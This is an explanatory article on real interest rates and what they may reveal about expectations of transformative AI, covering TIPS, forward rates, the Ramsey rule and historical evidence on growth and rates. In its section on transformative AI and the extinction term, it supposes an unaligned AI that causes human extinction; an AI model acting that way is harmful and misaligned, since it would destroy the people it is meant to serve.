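# Real interest rates and the AI investment boom: what they signal and how they could slow it

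## Real interest rates and what sets them

A real interest rate is the interest rate on a loan minus expected inflation. It measures what a lender gains in goods and services, while the quoted rate measures the gain in money. Real rates affect how much households save, how much firms build and what governments pay on their debts. Economists have recently begun using them to gauge beliefs about artificial intelligence too, reasoning that people who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save. Real rates also affect what companies pay to finance data centres and power plants.

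### Nominal and real rates

Suppose someone lends $1,000 for a year at 5%, and prices rise by 3%. The borrower pays back $1,050, but goods that cost $1,000 at the start now cost $1,030, so the lender can buy about 1.9% more than before. The 5% is the nominal rate and the 1.9% is the real rate. Subtracting inflation from the nominal rate (5 − 3 = 2) comes close enough for most purposes. Neither side knows future inflation when they sign, so the real rate that guides their decision is the nominal rate minus the inflation they expect.

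Real rates are hard to measure over long periods because expected inflation is hard to observe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that earlier researchers mostly had to estimate expected inflation before subtracting it from nominal rates. Inflation-linked government bonds, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) in the United States, remove that step. The government raises or lowers the principal with consumer prices and pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted amount (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*).

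If prices rise by 3% in a year, a TIPS with a principal of $1,000 and an interest rate of 2% adjusts to a principal of $1,030 and pays about $20.60 in interest for the year. If prices rise by 10%, the principal becomes $1,100 and the interest $22. Either way the payments buy the same amount of goods, so an investor who pays $1,000 and holds to maturity gets a real return of 2% without having to forecast inflation. The Treasury sells TIPS with terms of 5, 10 and 30 years. It calculates real yields for 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30 years from market quotations and publishes them on its *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) page.

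The ten-year real Treasury yield was 2.92% on 16 November 2026, and the ordinary ten-year yield was 5.12% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). Traders call the 2.2-point gap breakeven inflation, because the two bonds pay the same if prices rise by that much a year on average. Comparing the two yields also shows how much of a rise in ordinary yields comes from real rates and how much from breakeven inflation. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, made this comparison and found that most of the increase in ten-year yields since late February 2026 was an increase in real rates.

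### Prices, yields and forward rates

A bond's yield is the yearly return it gives if bought at today's price and held to maturity. Yields and prices move in opposite directions. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the American securities regulator, gives an example. An investor buys a ten-year bond for $1,000 that pays 3% a year. A year later, new bonds pay 4%. Nobody will pay $1,000 for $30 a year when the same money buys $40 a year, so the price of the old bond drops to about $925. A buyer at that price gets $30 a year plus a $75 gain at maturity, which together give a yield of 4%.

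A longer bond pays below-market interest for more years, so its price has to fall further. The same calculation gives a price of about $830 for a 3% bond with 29 years left. An investor who correctly foresaw a large rise in long-term rates would therefore want to sell long bonds before it happened.

Yields on bonds of different lengths also imply rates for stretches of time that lie wholly in the future. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a market note from the German site aktiencheck.de, lists American real yields for 23 November 2026: 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty. If ten years average 2.78% and the first five yield 2.58%, the next five must yield about 2.98%. In compound form:

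(1.0278¹⁰ ÷ 1.0258⁵)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 2.98%

Economists call this the five-year forward rate, five years ahead. The same method gives about 3.4% for years eleven to thirty. These figures are approximate because the published yields are for bonds that pay interest before they mature. A thirty-year yield combines rates for next year with rates for the 2050s, while forward rates separate them by period. Someone who expects AI to remake the economy in the late 2030s but change little in the next few years would look for the effect in forward rates for the late 2030s.

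### What a long yield contains

It is tempting to treat a long real yield as a forecast of future short-term rates. Only part of it is. Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, a staff note from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, break yields down as follows:

- real yield = expected average of future real short-term rates + real term premium
- TIPS yield = real yield + liquidity premium
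- nominal yield = real yield + expected inflation + inflation risk premium

An investor with ten years to invest can buy a ten-year bond or make a series of short loans, renewing each as it falls due. The term premium is the extra yield investors require to hold the long bond instead. *Treasury Term Premia* (Adrian, Crump and colleagues, 2014) defines it as compensation for the risk that short-term yields do not evolve as investors expected.

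The liquidity premium arises because TIPS are harder to trade quickly than ordinary government bonds, so investors demand a higher yield to hold them. In the original *Tips from TIPS* paper, D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2018) estimate that TIPS yields exceeded true real yields by as much as 1 percentage point when TIPS were new and by up to 3 percentage points during the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

These premiums also make breakeven inflation an unreliable forecast. At an auction of ten-year TIPS on 19 November 2026, the breakeven rate was 2.15%. *US-Anleihen* reports that David Enna, who writes the TIPS site Tipswatch, considered this a highly unlikely prediction of inflation and attributed it to that week's market turbulence.

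A companion note, also titled *US-Anleihen* (2026), compares the Federal Reserve's policy rate of 4.00% with inflation of 3.7%, which gives a real short-term rate of about 0.3%. Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.88%. Investors may have expected the central bank to raise rates a good deal further, or they may have wanted a bigger premium for government debt and uncertainty. According to the note, the figures cannot separate these two explanations. Some of the gap probably arises because the calculation uses past inflation. If investors expected inflation nearer 2%, the real short-term rate they faced was also closer to 2%.

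### Saving and investment

The real interest rate in the bond market is the price that balances the supply of funds with the demand for them. Households that spend less than they earn supply funds, while firms that want to build things and governments that spend more than they collect demand them.

In a hypothetical economy with a real interest rate of 3%, households want to save $110 billion a year and firms want to invest the same amount. Each one-point rise in the rate raises saving by $10 billion and reduces investment by $10 billion. Then a new technology gives firms another $20 billion of projects worth doing at 3%. Firms now want to invest $130 billion, but households want to save only $110 billion, so firms competing for funds bid up the rate until it reaches 4%, where saving and investment both equal $120 billion.

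Suppose households also expect the technology to make them richer, so they save $20 billion less at every real rate. Saving and investment now balance at 5%, with both back at $110 billion. The real rate has risen by two points, but investment is no higher than before the technology arrived.

In a speech quoted in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr predicted that AI would cause both of these shifts. Firms would need more capital, he argued, and households expecting higher lifetime earnings could save less. The Ramsey rule is the standard formula for the household half of this argument. It ties the real rate to how impatient people are, how fast they expect consumption to grow and how much they dislike uneven consumption.

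In real economies, many such forces act at once. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, models the advanced economies with a demand curve for capital, covering firms and governments, and a supply curve for the wealth that households want to hold. He finds that the safe real rate that balances the two has fallen by about 5 percentage points since 1970, and that supply shifted more than demand. Households wanted to hold more wealth because retirements grew longer and slower growth reduced the future income they could count on. He also finds that the slopes of both curves changed, so the constant $10 billion per point in the example above is a simplification. How far a given investment boom raises rates depends on how readily savers respond, which can change over time.

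### The neutral rate and the reach of central banks

Central banks set very short-term interest rates, but their power over rates is limited. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2014, explained the limits in Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low?* (2015). If a central bank holds rates too high, borrowing costs exceed what new investments can earn, so firms stop investing and the economy slows until the bank has to reverse course. If it holds them too low, the economy overheats and inflation rises. The real rate consistent with full employment lies between the two, and the bank can only estimate it, not choose it.

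Bernanke calls this the equilibrium rate. Many economists call it the neutral rate, or r∗ ("r-star"), and define it as the short-term real rate that would hold once temporary disturbances have passed. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists often estimate it as the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, using a statistical model to strip out the premiums. Estimates vary by model, and Kim and colleagues found a range of 0.5% to 2% for the United States. Most estimates have risen by about a percentage point since around 2020.

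A central bank has less influence over real interest rates at longer horizons. Suppose it keeps the real short-term rate two points above neutral for three years and then lets it return to neutral. That adds 0.6 points to the average over ten years, 0.2 points to the average over thirty, and nothing to a forward rate that begins in year ten. Short and long rates can even move in opposite directions for a while. *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported that ten-year yields were falling at the end of November 2026 while the Federal Reserve prepared to raise short-term rates.

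Hillenbrand showed in 2025 that most of the fall in long-term American yields between 1989 and 2021 took place in three-day windows around the Federal Reserve's meetings, which seems to suggest that the Fed has a lot of influence over those yields. Christensen and Rudebusch doubt that the meetings caused the decline, since the real effects of monetary policy fade. Investors may instead have used the meetings to update their views about slow-moving trends outside the Fed's control. The pattern also hasn't held in the 2020s, when the same windows account for none of the rise in long-term yields.

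The direction of cause and effect between real rates and growth depends on the time horizon. Real rates that are too high cause low growth over a few years, as Chow and colleagues note, but over decades high growth causes high real rates. Researchers looking for expectations about AI therefore have to focus on long-term rates, which monetary policy affects least.

### From the safe rate to the cost of capital

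A firm's cost of capital is the return it must pay its lenders and shareholders, which is the safe rate the US Treasury pays plus a premium for risk. If the safe real rate is 3%, lenders want 1.5 points more and shareholders want 5 points more, a firm that raises half its money from each has a real cost of capital of 6.25%. It should not build a data centre that it expects to earn 6%. If the safe rate falls to 2% and the premiums stay the same, the cost of capital is 5.25% and the data centre is worth building.

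The premiums change, however. In Rachel's model, a rise in the risk premium lowers the safe rate almost one for one, so the return investors require on risky projects stays roughly the same. Low government yields therefore don't guarantee that builders can raise money cheaply.

### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Researchers use "transformative AI" to mean AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term is looser than "human-level AI", because a system could transform the economy without matching every human ability. Chow and colleagues divide transformative AI into two cases. In the first, the AI is aligned, meaning it acts in line with human values, and it pushes growth of world output above 30% a year. In the second, the AI is unaligned and causes human extinction.

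The 30% figure comes from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who defined explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the modern pace. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in under three and is almost fourteen times its original size after a decade. Chow and colleagues treat the number as a rough benchmark, since nothing like it has ever happened.

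In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish asked what long-term real interest rates reveal about people's expectations of transformative AI. They observed that real rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either such AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Interest rates could also hold AI back. Data centres, power supply, chip plants and robot factories all need capital before they earn anything. If saving does not grow along with the demand for capital, the cost of capital rises and some of these projects go unbuilt. Expectations could make this worse, because the more firmly households believe that AI will make them rich, the less reason they have to save, which raises the cost of capital further.

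## Why expected explosive growth or extinction should raise real rates

In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use intuition and a single formula to argue that expecting transformative AI should raise real rates. In their November 2023 paper, they check whether the result holds across the main families of models that economists use to price bonds. The formulas below follow that version. The abstract of a December 2024 version, which Climateer Investing (2025) reposted, contains the same central claim.

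### The argument in steps

1. Transformative AI would either make consumption grow much faster or kill everyone.
2. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save and more reason to borrow.
3. When people want to save less and borrow more, real rates rise until lending and borrowing match again.
4. Long-term real rates are low.
5. So either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive before those bonds mature, or the bond market is wrong.

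The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, shortly before Chow and colleagues wrote the post. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. By November 2026 the American 30-year real yield was about 3.2%, so the claim that long rates are low is weaker than it was.

For the argument to hold, growth must also be broad enough for the typical investor to expect a share of it. A critic added this condition when restating the argument in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* (the EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect public information).

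The real rate on a bond depends on how much people will be consuming when the bond pays, regardless of whether AI takes off suddenly or gradually. Consumption can grow much more slowly than output. An economy could produce 30% more every year and put nearly all of the increase into data centres and robot factories. Households would then have little more to spend for a while, and much less reason to stop saving.

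Chow and colleagues think beliefs about AI are much harder to infer from share prices than from real interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of it lowers their prices, while hope for growth can raise them. The companies that build the technology may not be listed, or governments may seize their profits. Fast growth can also lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. If dividends grow at 2% a year and investors require a 5% return, a share is worth about 33 times its yearly dividend. If growth rises to 30% and the required return to 61%, a combination the formula below can produce, the share is worth about 3 times its dividend.

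### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to save one more dollar for a year at a real rate r. She gives up a dollar of spending now and gets 1 + r dollars of spending next year. If that trade would make her better off she should save more, and if it would make her worse off she should save less. She is content with her plan only when both sides are worth the same to her:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × E[u′(C₁)]

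C₀ and C₁ are her consumption this year and next year. Marginal utility, u′(C), is the benefit of a little extra consumption to someone who already consumes C. The right-hand side multiplies next year's benefit by a discount for impatience, ρ, and by the chance that humanity survives, 1 − δ. E means the average over the futures she thinks possible. Economists call this condition the Euler equation.

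Extra consumption matters less to people who already consume a lot. Economists usually write the value of an extra dollar of consumption as u′(C) = C^(−γ), where C is consumption. If γ is 1, doubling consumption halves that value, and if γ is 2, doubling it cuts the value to a quarter. A person with a high γ therefore dislikes uneven consumption, since an extra dollar does her much less good in a rich year than in a poor one. Chow and colleagues use the inverse, 1/γ, called the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people move spending between years when interest rates change.

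Dividing both sides by u′(C₀) leaves the average of (C₁/C₀)^(−γ) on the right. If the growth of log consumption follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation σ, that average equals e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − δ) is close to −δ when δ is small, gives the Ramsey rule with terms for extinction and uncertainty:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

The real rate is higher when people are impatient, may not survive, or expect to be richer, and lower when they are unsure how rich they will be. In the post, Chow and colleagues drop the uncertainty term and include the chance of death in ρ, which leaves r = ρ + γg.

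The rule describes a balance between the real rate and expected growth, so g has to be the growth that people expect after they have adjusted their plans. If good news about AI leads them to spend more this year, consumption grows a little more slowly afterward, and the rate rises less than the original forecast of g would suggest. If the economy cannot produce more consumer goods this year, people cannot all spend more, and the rate rises by the full amount that forecast implies. Chow and colleagues assume the second case for simplicity.

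### What the rule gives for 30% growth

With impatience of 1% a year, no risk of extinction and no uncertainty, the rule gives these real rates:

| Consumption growth | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% a year | 16% | 31% | 61% |

The middle column is the example in Chow and colleagues' post. If consumption rises by 30% and γ is 1, an extra dollar next year is worth only 1/1.3 as much to a person as a dollar today, or about 77 cents. She will lend a dollar only if she gets back at least $1.30, plus a little for impatience. If γ is 2, next year's dollar is worth about 59 cents to her, and she wants about $1.71 back, a rate of 71%. The rule gives 61% because it treats growth and interest as continuously compounded. The gap is negligible at ordinary growth rates.

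Economists disagree widely about γ. Chow and colleagues report that most calibrations imply values between 0.5 and 5, and they cite an estimate of 10 from mortgage borrowers. Their own cross-country regressions suggest a value near 0.5. At 30% growth, the rule therefore gives a real rate anywhere from 16% to about 300%. That range is too wide to predict the rate well, but the rule is still useful for telling whether investors confidently expect explosive growth soon, since even 16% is three times higher than any real rate in Chow and colleagues' data.

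Timing matters as much as γ. Suppose everyone knows that growth will stay at 2% for twenty years and then jump to 30%. With γ at 1, the ten-year real rate stays at 3%. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity yields the average of twenty years at 3% and ten years at 31%, which is 12.3%. The forward rate for the last ten years is 31%.

### Extinction

Nobody can collect on a bond after human extinction, so a yearly extinction probability δ acts like extra impatience. Each percentage point of δ adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

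Chow and colleagues illustrate this with a loan. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and that otherwise your income will stay the same. At a real rate of 0%, you can borrow $10 now and repay $5 on average, because you repay only if humanity survives. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the rate reaches 100%, at which point you would owe $20 if humanity survives.

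Risks that build up over decades have smaller effects. A 10% chance of extinction spread over ten years adds about 1.1 points to the ten-year rate, and a 50% chance spread over thirty years adds 2.3 points to the thirty-year rate. Raising the rate from 3% to 31%, as 30% growth does in the table, would take about a 24% chance of extinction every year. One advantage of the extinction term over the growth term is that it doesn't depend on γ, which measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption.

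### Would people who expect doom save less?

One commenter on the post doubted that people who expect the world to end borrow money to spend before it does. Banks also seldom give large unsecured loans to people with a terminal illness, and they would presumably treat someone who expects the world to end the same way.

Rates can rise without a spending spree. Chow and colleagues write that someone who finds rates too low should borrow "or at least save less". A worker who halves her pension contributions leaves less money for others to borrow, just as a borrower does. Chow and colleagues also suggest that philanthropists who expect AI soon borrow to fund AI safety work, which would raise demand for loans.

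The same commenter had a better objection. A card player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it will be, because her choices matter only in that case. By the same logic, people should plan for the worlds in which humanity survives, where they will be glad of their savings. This is right if the end would come before the money could do any good. Someone who borrows a million dollars today because the world may end tomorrow gets little for it, and owes a great deal if the world doesn't end. But if the danger is five years away, people can enjoy what they spend in those five years whether or not the world ends afterwards.

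A second commenter gave a numerical example. A woman has $5 million to spend over 50 years, earns no interest and has a γ of 1, so she spends $100,000 a year. She then learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. Her best response is to spend $182,000 a year until then and $91,000 a year afterwards if she survives. The commenter thought she would gain so little from the change that she probably wouldn't bother. The gain is worth about as much to her as 3% more spending in every year of her life, and she has to nearly double her spending for five years to get it.

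If everyone followed her plan, the economy would have to produce far more consumer goods immediately, which it can't. Real rates would rise until people were content to keep their old plans. In this example, a bond that pays out just after the fifth year would have to double their money, a return of about 15% a year.

If most people ignore such gains, someone else has to move the rate. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that rates can stay low even when transformative AI is near, unless savers become worried enough to change how much they save. Chow and colleagues reply to a similar point with models in which households are short-sighted but financial markets are not. In those models, rates still rise because traders sell bonds in advance. The theory does not establish whether real traders have the conviction and capital to do so.

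Parents who expect to die early may keep saving for their children, but they would not have this motive if they expected extinction, because their children would die too. Studies of how individuals respond to their own risk of death, which Chow and colleagues use as evidence, may therefore understate how much a risk of extinction would reduce saving.

### Relative consumption and new goods

The growth half of the argument depends on extra consumption mattering less to richer people. If people cared only about how their consumption compares with the average, growth that lifted everyone equally would leave those comparisons unchanged. An extra dollar would matter as much as before, and nobody would have a reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept that expected explosive growth would not move real rates in that case, but they answer that people also care about their absolute consumption,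 so rates would still rise. Rates also rise with growth if people compare what they consume now with what they consumed in the past.

One commenter on the post said a secure and prosperous future would make them want to invest more, to have more influence over it. This is a version of the same objection, since influence depends on having more than others.

New products, such as antibiotics, which no one could buy in 1800 at any price, raise a different difficulty. Chow and colleagues cite the economist Philip Trammell's 2023 result that a steady supply of new goods can keep marginal utility high even while consumption grows without limit. If people expect AI to produce treatments that add decades to their lives, they may want to save for them. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* judged that new goods have historically weakened the fall in marginal utility considerably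 but not eliminated it. If AI follows that pattern, the effect resembles a lower γ, and the table above still gives 16% when γ is only 0.5.

Neither objection touches the extinction half of the argument, because new goods and social rank are no use to the dead.

### How uncertainty pulls rates down

Suppose γ is 1 and a person's consumption will either double or halve next year, with equal chances. An extra dollar will be worth half as much to her if her consumption doubles and twice as much if it halves. On average, a safe dollar next year is therefore worth 1.25 times what it would be if she knew her consumption would stay the same. She saves more as a precaution, and the real rate falls. The term −½γ²σ² is the effect of this precautionary saving on the rate.

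In ordinary times the term is tiny. With γ at 1 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it lowers the rate by 0.02 points. But it grows with the square of σ, so large uncertainty could in principle cancel the growth term. That happens when ½γ²σ² = γg, or:

σ = √(2g/γ)

For growth of 30% a year, σ would have to be about 77 percentage points if γ is 1 and 55 points if γ is 2. Even in the second case, people would have to believe that each year brings roughly a one-in-six chance of their consumption falling by 22% or more, during the fastest boom in history. By this measure, uncertainty seems unlikely to keep rates low.

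But investors mostly don't know whether growth will explode at all, so a bell curve around 30% describes their uncertainty poorly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that consumption grows at 30% a year for the next ten years and a 50% chance that it grows at 2%. The correct ten-year real rate is 9.3%, not the 17% that the rule gives with γ at 1 and average growth of 16%. The bond's payment is worth very little in the futures where everyone is rich, so its price comes almost entirely from the ordinary futures, which have a 50% chance of happening.

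A 50% chance of extinction within the same ten years would give almost the same rate, 9.9%. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains the similarity with the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future state. The price of a safe bond is the average of this factor over all states. The factor is zero after extinction, and it could also be zero in a post-scarcity economy where everyone can consume as much as they like. In Chow and colleagues' numerical model, raising the share of AI arrivals that end in extinction from none to all increases the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. It would therefore be hard to tell from a high real rate which of the two outcomes investors expected.

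In the coin-flip example, no future is worse than ordinary growth. Chow and colleagues show that news must raise the real rate if it raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none. The risk of an AI catastrophe that people survive but that leaves them poor lowers the real rate, because a bond that still pays would then be especially valuable. If γ is 2, a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that cuts consumption by 40% lowers the real rate by about 3.5 points, whereas a 2% yearly chance of extinction raises it by 2 points.

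A fairly small chance of poverty can offset the effect of a large chance of riches on real rates. In the earlier example, there was a 50% chance of explosive growth over ten years. If there is also a 10% chance of ending up with 59% less than ordinary growth would have provided, and a 40% chance of ordinary growth, the ten-year rate doesn't change when γ is 2. When γ is 1, the loss would have to be 82%. A worker who thinks AI might make her skills worthless could plausibly fear a 59% loss, even if she also thinks AI will probably make the country rich.

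### Uninsurable risks and overlapping generations

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as if it contained a single household. Real households face risks of their own, such as losing a job during a boom, and often can't insure against them. Chow and colleagues take up a model by the economist Iván Werning in which this changes the rule to:

r = ρ + δ + γg − k

The constant k reflects the risk facing the person who most wants to save, since that person's willingness to hold bonds sets the rate. If k is 2 points, the real rate is 1% instead of 3% when growth is 2%, and 29% instead of 31% when growth is 30%. The increase in growth raises the rate by 28 points with or without k.

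Werning's result assumes that individual risks do not change with total output. Chow and colleagues also consider a version in which they do, and find that higher future consumption still raises the rate, all else equal. That condition might not hold with AI. If the technology that speeds up growth also threatens people's wages, k rises along with g, and the effect on the rate depends on which rises more.

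Overlapping-generations models drop the assumption that households live forever. In the simplest one, people work when young, live off their savings when old, and have a γ of 1. The rule becomes r = ρ + g plus a constant that depends on population growth and on capital's share of income. Each extra point of growth again adds a point to the real rate, but for a different reason. The young save the same fraction of their wages however fast the economy grows, so when growth is fast, their savings buy little capital relative to the size of the next generation's economy. Capital is then scarce and earns a high return.

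Inequality is a harder objection to answer. If only a small group in Silicon Valley expects to become rich, everyone else may go on saving as before. Chow and colleagues agree that this would dampen the effect on rates, but give two reasons why it should not eliminate the effect. First, asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so the people who expect the largest gains may also have the most influence on the rate. Second, they argue that growth of 30% a year across the whole economy would be impossible unless the benefits were also widespread.

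The second reason is weaker. Output could grow at 30% a year with most of the gains going to the owners of capital, while the households that hold safe bonds might expect to gain little or fear for their wages. In Maresca's 2026 model, which combines differences between households with an AI that can automate most human labour, the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11% (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

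## Whether growth and mortality have moved real rates in the past

If the Ramsey rule describes actual bond markets, real rates should have been higher when and where people expected faster growth. Chow and colleagues found this pattern in data from the past few decades. Economists who looked at longer periods found a weak link or none.

### Real yields and the growth that followed

Chow and colleagues first compare the real yield on inflation-linked bonds, taken on the last trading day of each year, with average GDP growth over the term of the bond. Their data start in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. Faster growth tended to follow higher yields.

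For ten-year bonds, Chow and colleagues' fitted line predicts growth of 2.6% a year from the American yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% from the British yield of −0.2%. Each extra percentage point of yield therefore goes with about one extra point of growth. The researchers warn against taking these predictions seriously, and they don't test the relationship formally.

There is less evidence here than the number of data points suggests. One data point pairs the yield at the end of 2000 with growth from 2001 to 2010, and the next pairs the yield at the end of 2001 with growth from 2002 to 2011, so the two share nine years of growth. Without the overlaps, the ten-year data shrink to about ten observations from four countries, whose economies often boom and slump together. Real yields also drifted down over the period for reasons that may have little to do with growth, such as longer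 retirements and ageing populations.

### Changes in growth forecasts

A better test uses what people expected at the time. Consensus Economics, a company that surveys professional forecasters, collects ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. Chow and colleagues compare these growth forecasts with ten-year real rates. For fourteen countries, they use the yields on inflation-linked bonds. For the wider panel, they take the yield on ordinary bonds and subtract forecast inflation and an allowance for the risk that the government defaults.

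The table shows how many points the real rate rose, on average, for each extra point of expected growth. The first row compares levels, and the others compare changes over time.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked, GDP growth | Inflation-linked, consumption growth | Wider panel, GDP growth | Wider panel, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change between surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
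| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

All sixteen estimates are positive, and all but one (the 0.28) are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates based on changes more than those based on levels, because a constant error in measuring a country's real rate cancels out when they compare the country with itself. The estimates based on changes average 0.53. If the Ramsey rule holds and nothing else affects the result, this average estimates γ, which measures how much people dislike uneven consumption.

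But changes in growth forecasts account for only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. Christensen and Rudebusch write that economists usually attribute the decline in real rates before 2020 to several forces, including slower productivity growth, ageing, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving in emerging markets.

The estimates in levels are also only a third as large in the wider panel. Chow and colleagues suggest that noisy measures of inflation expectations and default risk explain some of the difference. Random errors in the real rate would make the estimates less precise but not smaller on average, so for this explanation to hold, the errors would have to be larger in countries that expect fast growth.

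The default adjustment might produce such errors. Chow and colleagues assume that bondholders recover 60% of what they are owed when a government defaults, but they subtract the full yearly probability of default from the yield. If insurance against default costs 2 points a year, their formula implies a default probability of about 5% a year. The expected loss is only 40% of that, or 2 points, so subtracting 5 points makes the estimated safe rate too low. If riskier countries also tend to expect faster growth, this would shrink the estimated link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues report that the link stays positive and significant when they subtract only the cost of the insurance.

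None of these comparisons shows that growth expectations caused the change in rates. When an economy recovers from a recession, forecasters may expect more growth while investors expect the central bank to raise rates, without either belief causing the other.

The coefficients in the table are correlations, so they can't establish on their own that higher growth expectations raise real rates. Chow and colleagues designed a test of causation using news of valuable patents, which can raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates. If real rates rise after such news, higher expected growth is probably the cause. Their November 2023 draft marks the section on this test "In progress" and gives no results. In the abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they say that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates.

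### Longer records

In *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (2015), Hamilton, Harris and colleagues examined data going back to the 19th century for several countries. They concluded that the link between the equilibrium real rate and trend growth is "much more tenuous than widely believed".

Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015) compares average growth and average real rates over seven US expansions between 1969 and 2007. Expansions with faster growth had lower real rates, but the correlation becomes modestly positive if the short expansion that ended in 1981 is left out.

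A result that changes sign when one of seven observations is dropped is weak evidence for either side. That observation is also unusual, because the Federal Reserve was holding rates high to bring down inflation and its policy slowed the economy. A study that mixes short and long periods may therefore find a negative link between growth and rates even if expected growth raises rates in the long run.

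In *Why so low for so long?* (2017), Borio, Disyatat and two colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, test whether real rates in 19 countries followed output growth, productivity growth, demographics, the price of capital goods, inequality and risk from 1870 to 2016. In the 2019 version, they report that some of the expected relationships appear in certain periods, particularly the last 30 years, but disappear over the full sample. Lasting shifts in real rates instead coincide with changes in monetary regimes, the systems countries use to manage their money, such as the gold standard.

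In conference slides from 2020, Borio and colleagues also criticise much of the research on falling real rates. Many studies assume that saving and investment determine the real rate and then estimate how much each cause contributed to the decline, so they can't test the assumption. Rachel's model attributes part of the fall since 1970 to slower growth, but it has the same limitation and so provides little independent support for the Ramsey rule.

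Chow and colleagues' data start in 1985, and Borio and colleagues also find links in roughly that period. They disagree about whether the recent pattern reflects a general rule that older data are too poor to show, or a coincidence that becomes clear over a longer period.

The industrial revolution is the closest precedent for transformative AI, and it seems to count against the idea that faster growth raises real rates. Growth rose roughly tenfold, yet Schmelzing (2019) estimates that real rates declined steadily over the centuries. Chow and colleagues reply that his series comes from government bonds that were often risky. His estimates jump during the Napoleonic wars, for example, when lenders had good reason to fear default. People may also have become more patient, which would lower real rates.

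The reply is plausible because the predicted effect is small. If growth per person rose by two percentage points and each point added 0.53 points to the real rate, the rate would rise by about one point. A decline in default risk over the same centuries could easily offset that increase.

### Measuring expected inflation and expected growth

Chow and colleagues argue that the results conflict mainly because earlier researchers measured expected inflation badly. Schmelzing, Borio and colleagues, and Lunsford and West (2019) all estimated it from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, American inflation over the previous year was 3.7%. A simple forecast based on past inflation would have predicted 3.7% for the next year too, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A one-year loan at 5% would have had a real rate of 1.3% by the first forecast and 2.3% by the second. If real rates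 rise by 0.53 points for each extra point of growth, that one-point error is as large as the effect of almost two extra points of growth.

The errors are probably largest when a country changes its monetary regime, because past inflation is then a poor guide to future inflation. Some of the shifts that Borio and colleagues find at those times could therefore come from the way they measure real rates.

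Random errors in inflation are unlikely to explain the whole result, since many of them should average out across 19 countries and almost 150 years of data. The measure of growth may be a bigger problem. Nobody surveyed long-term growth expectations in 1870, so studies of long periods have to use actual growth. If people at the time expected something different, the estimated effect of expected growth shrinks toward zero. The lack of a link over the full sample is therefore weaker evidence against the Ramsey rule than it would be with good forecasts from the time, but the data from before the 1980s still don't support the rule.

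### The late 1990s

The American boom of the late 1990s is the most recent case in which a new technology clearly raised productivity growth. Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, then by about 2.5% to 3% a year in the second half of the 1990s as firms adopted computers and the internet.

The first ten-year TIPS, which the Treasury sold in January 1997, paid 3.375% interest, and those it sold in January 2000 paid 4.25%. The Treasury sets these rates close to the yield that buyers demand, so real yields rose by about 0.9 percentage points in three years. Chow and colleagues' estimates imply a rise of roughly this size if growth increases by 1 to 1.5 percentage points and investors expect the increase to last.

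Matthew Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, points out that real rates were much higher at the start of the late-1990s boom than when he was writing. The American ten-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. A rise as large as that of the late 1990s would have taken it to 2.5%, still well below its level when that boom began. Real rates can therefore be low even when investors expect a productivity boom of ordinary size.

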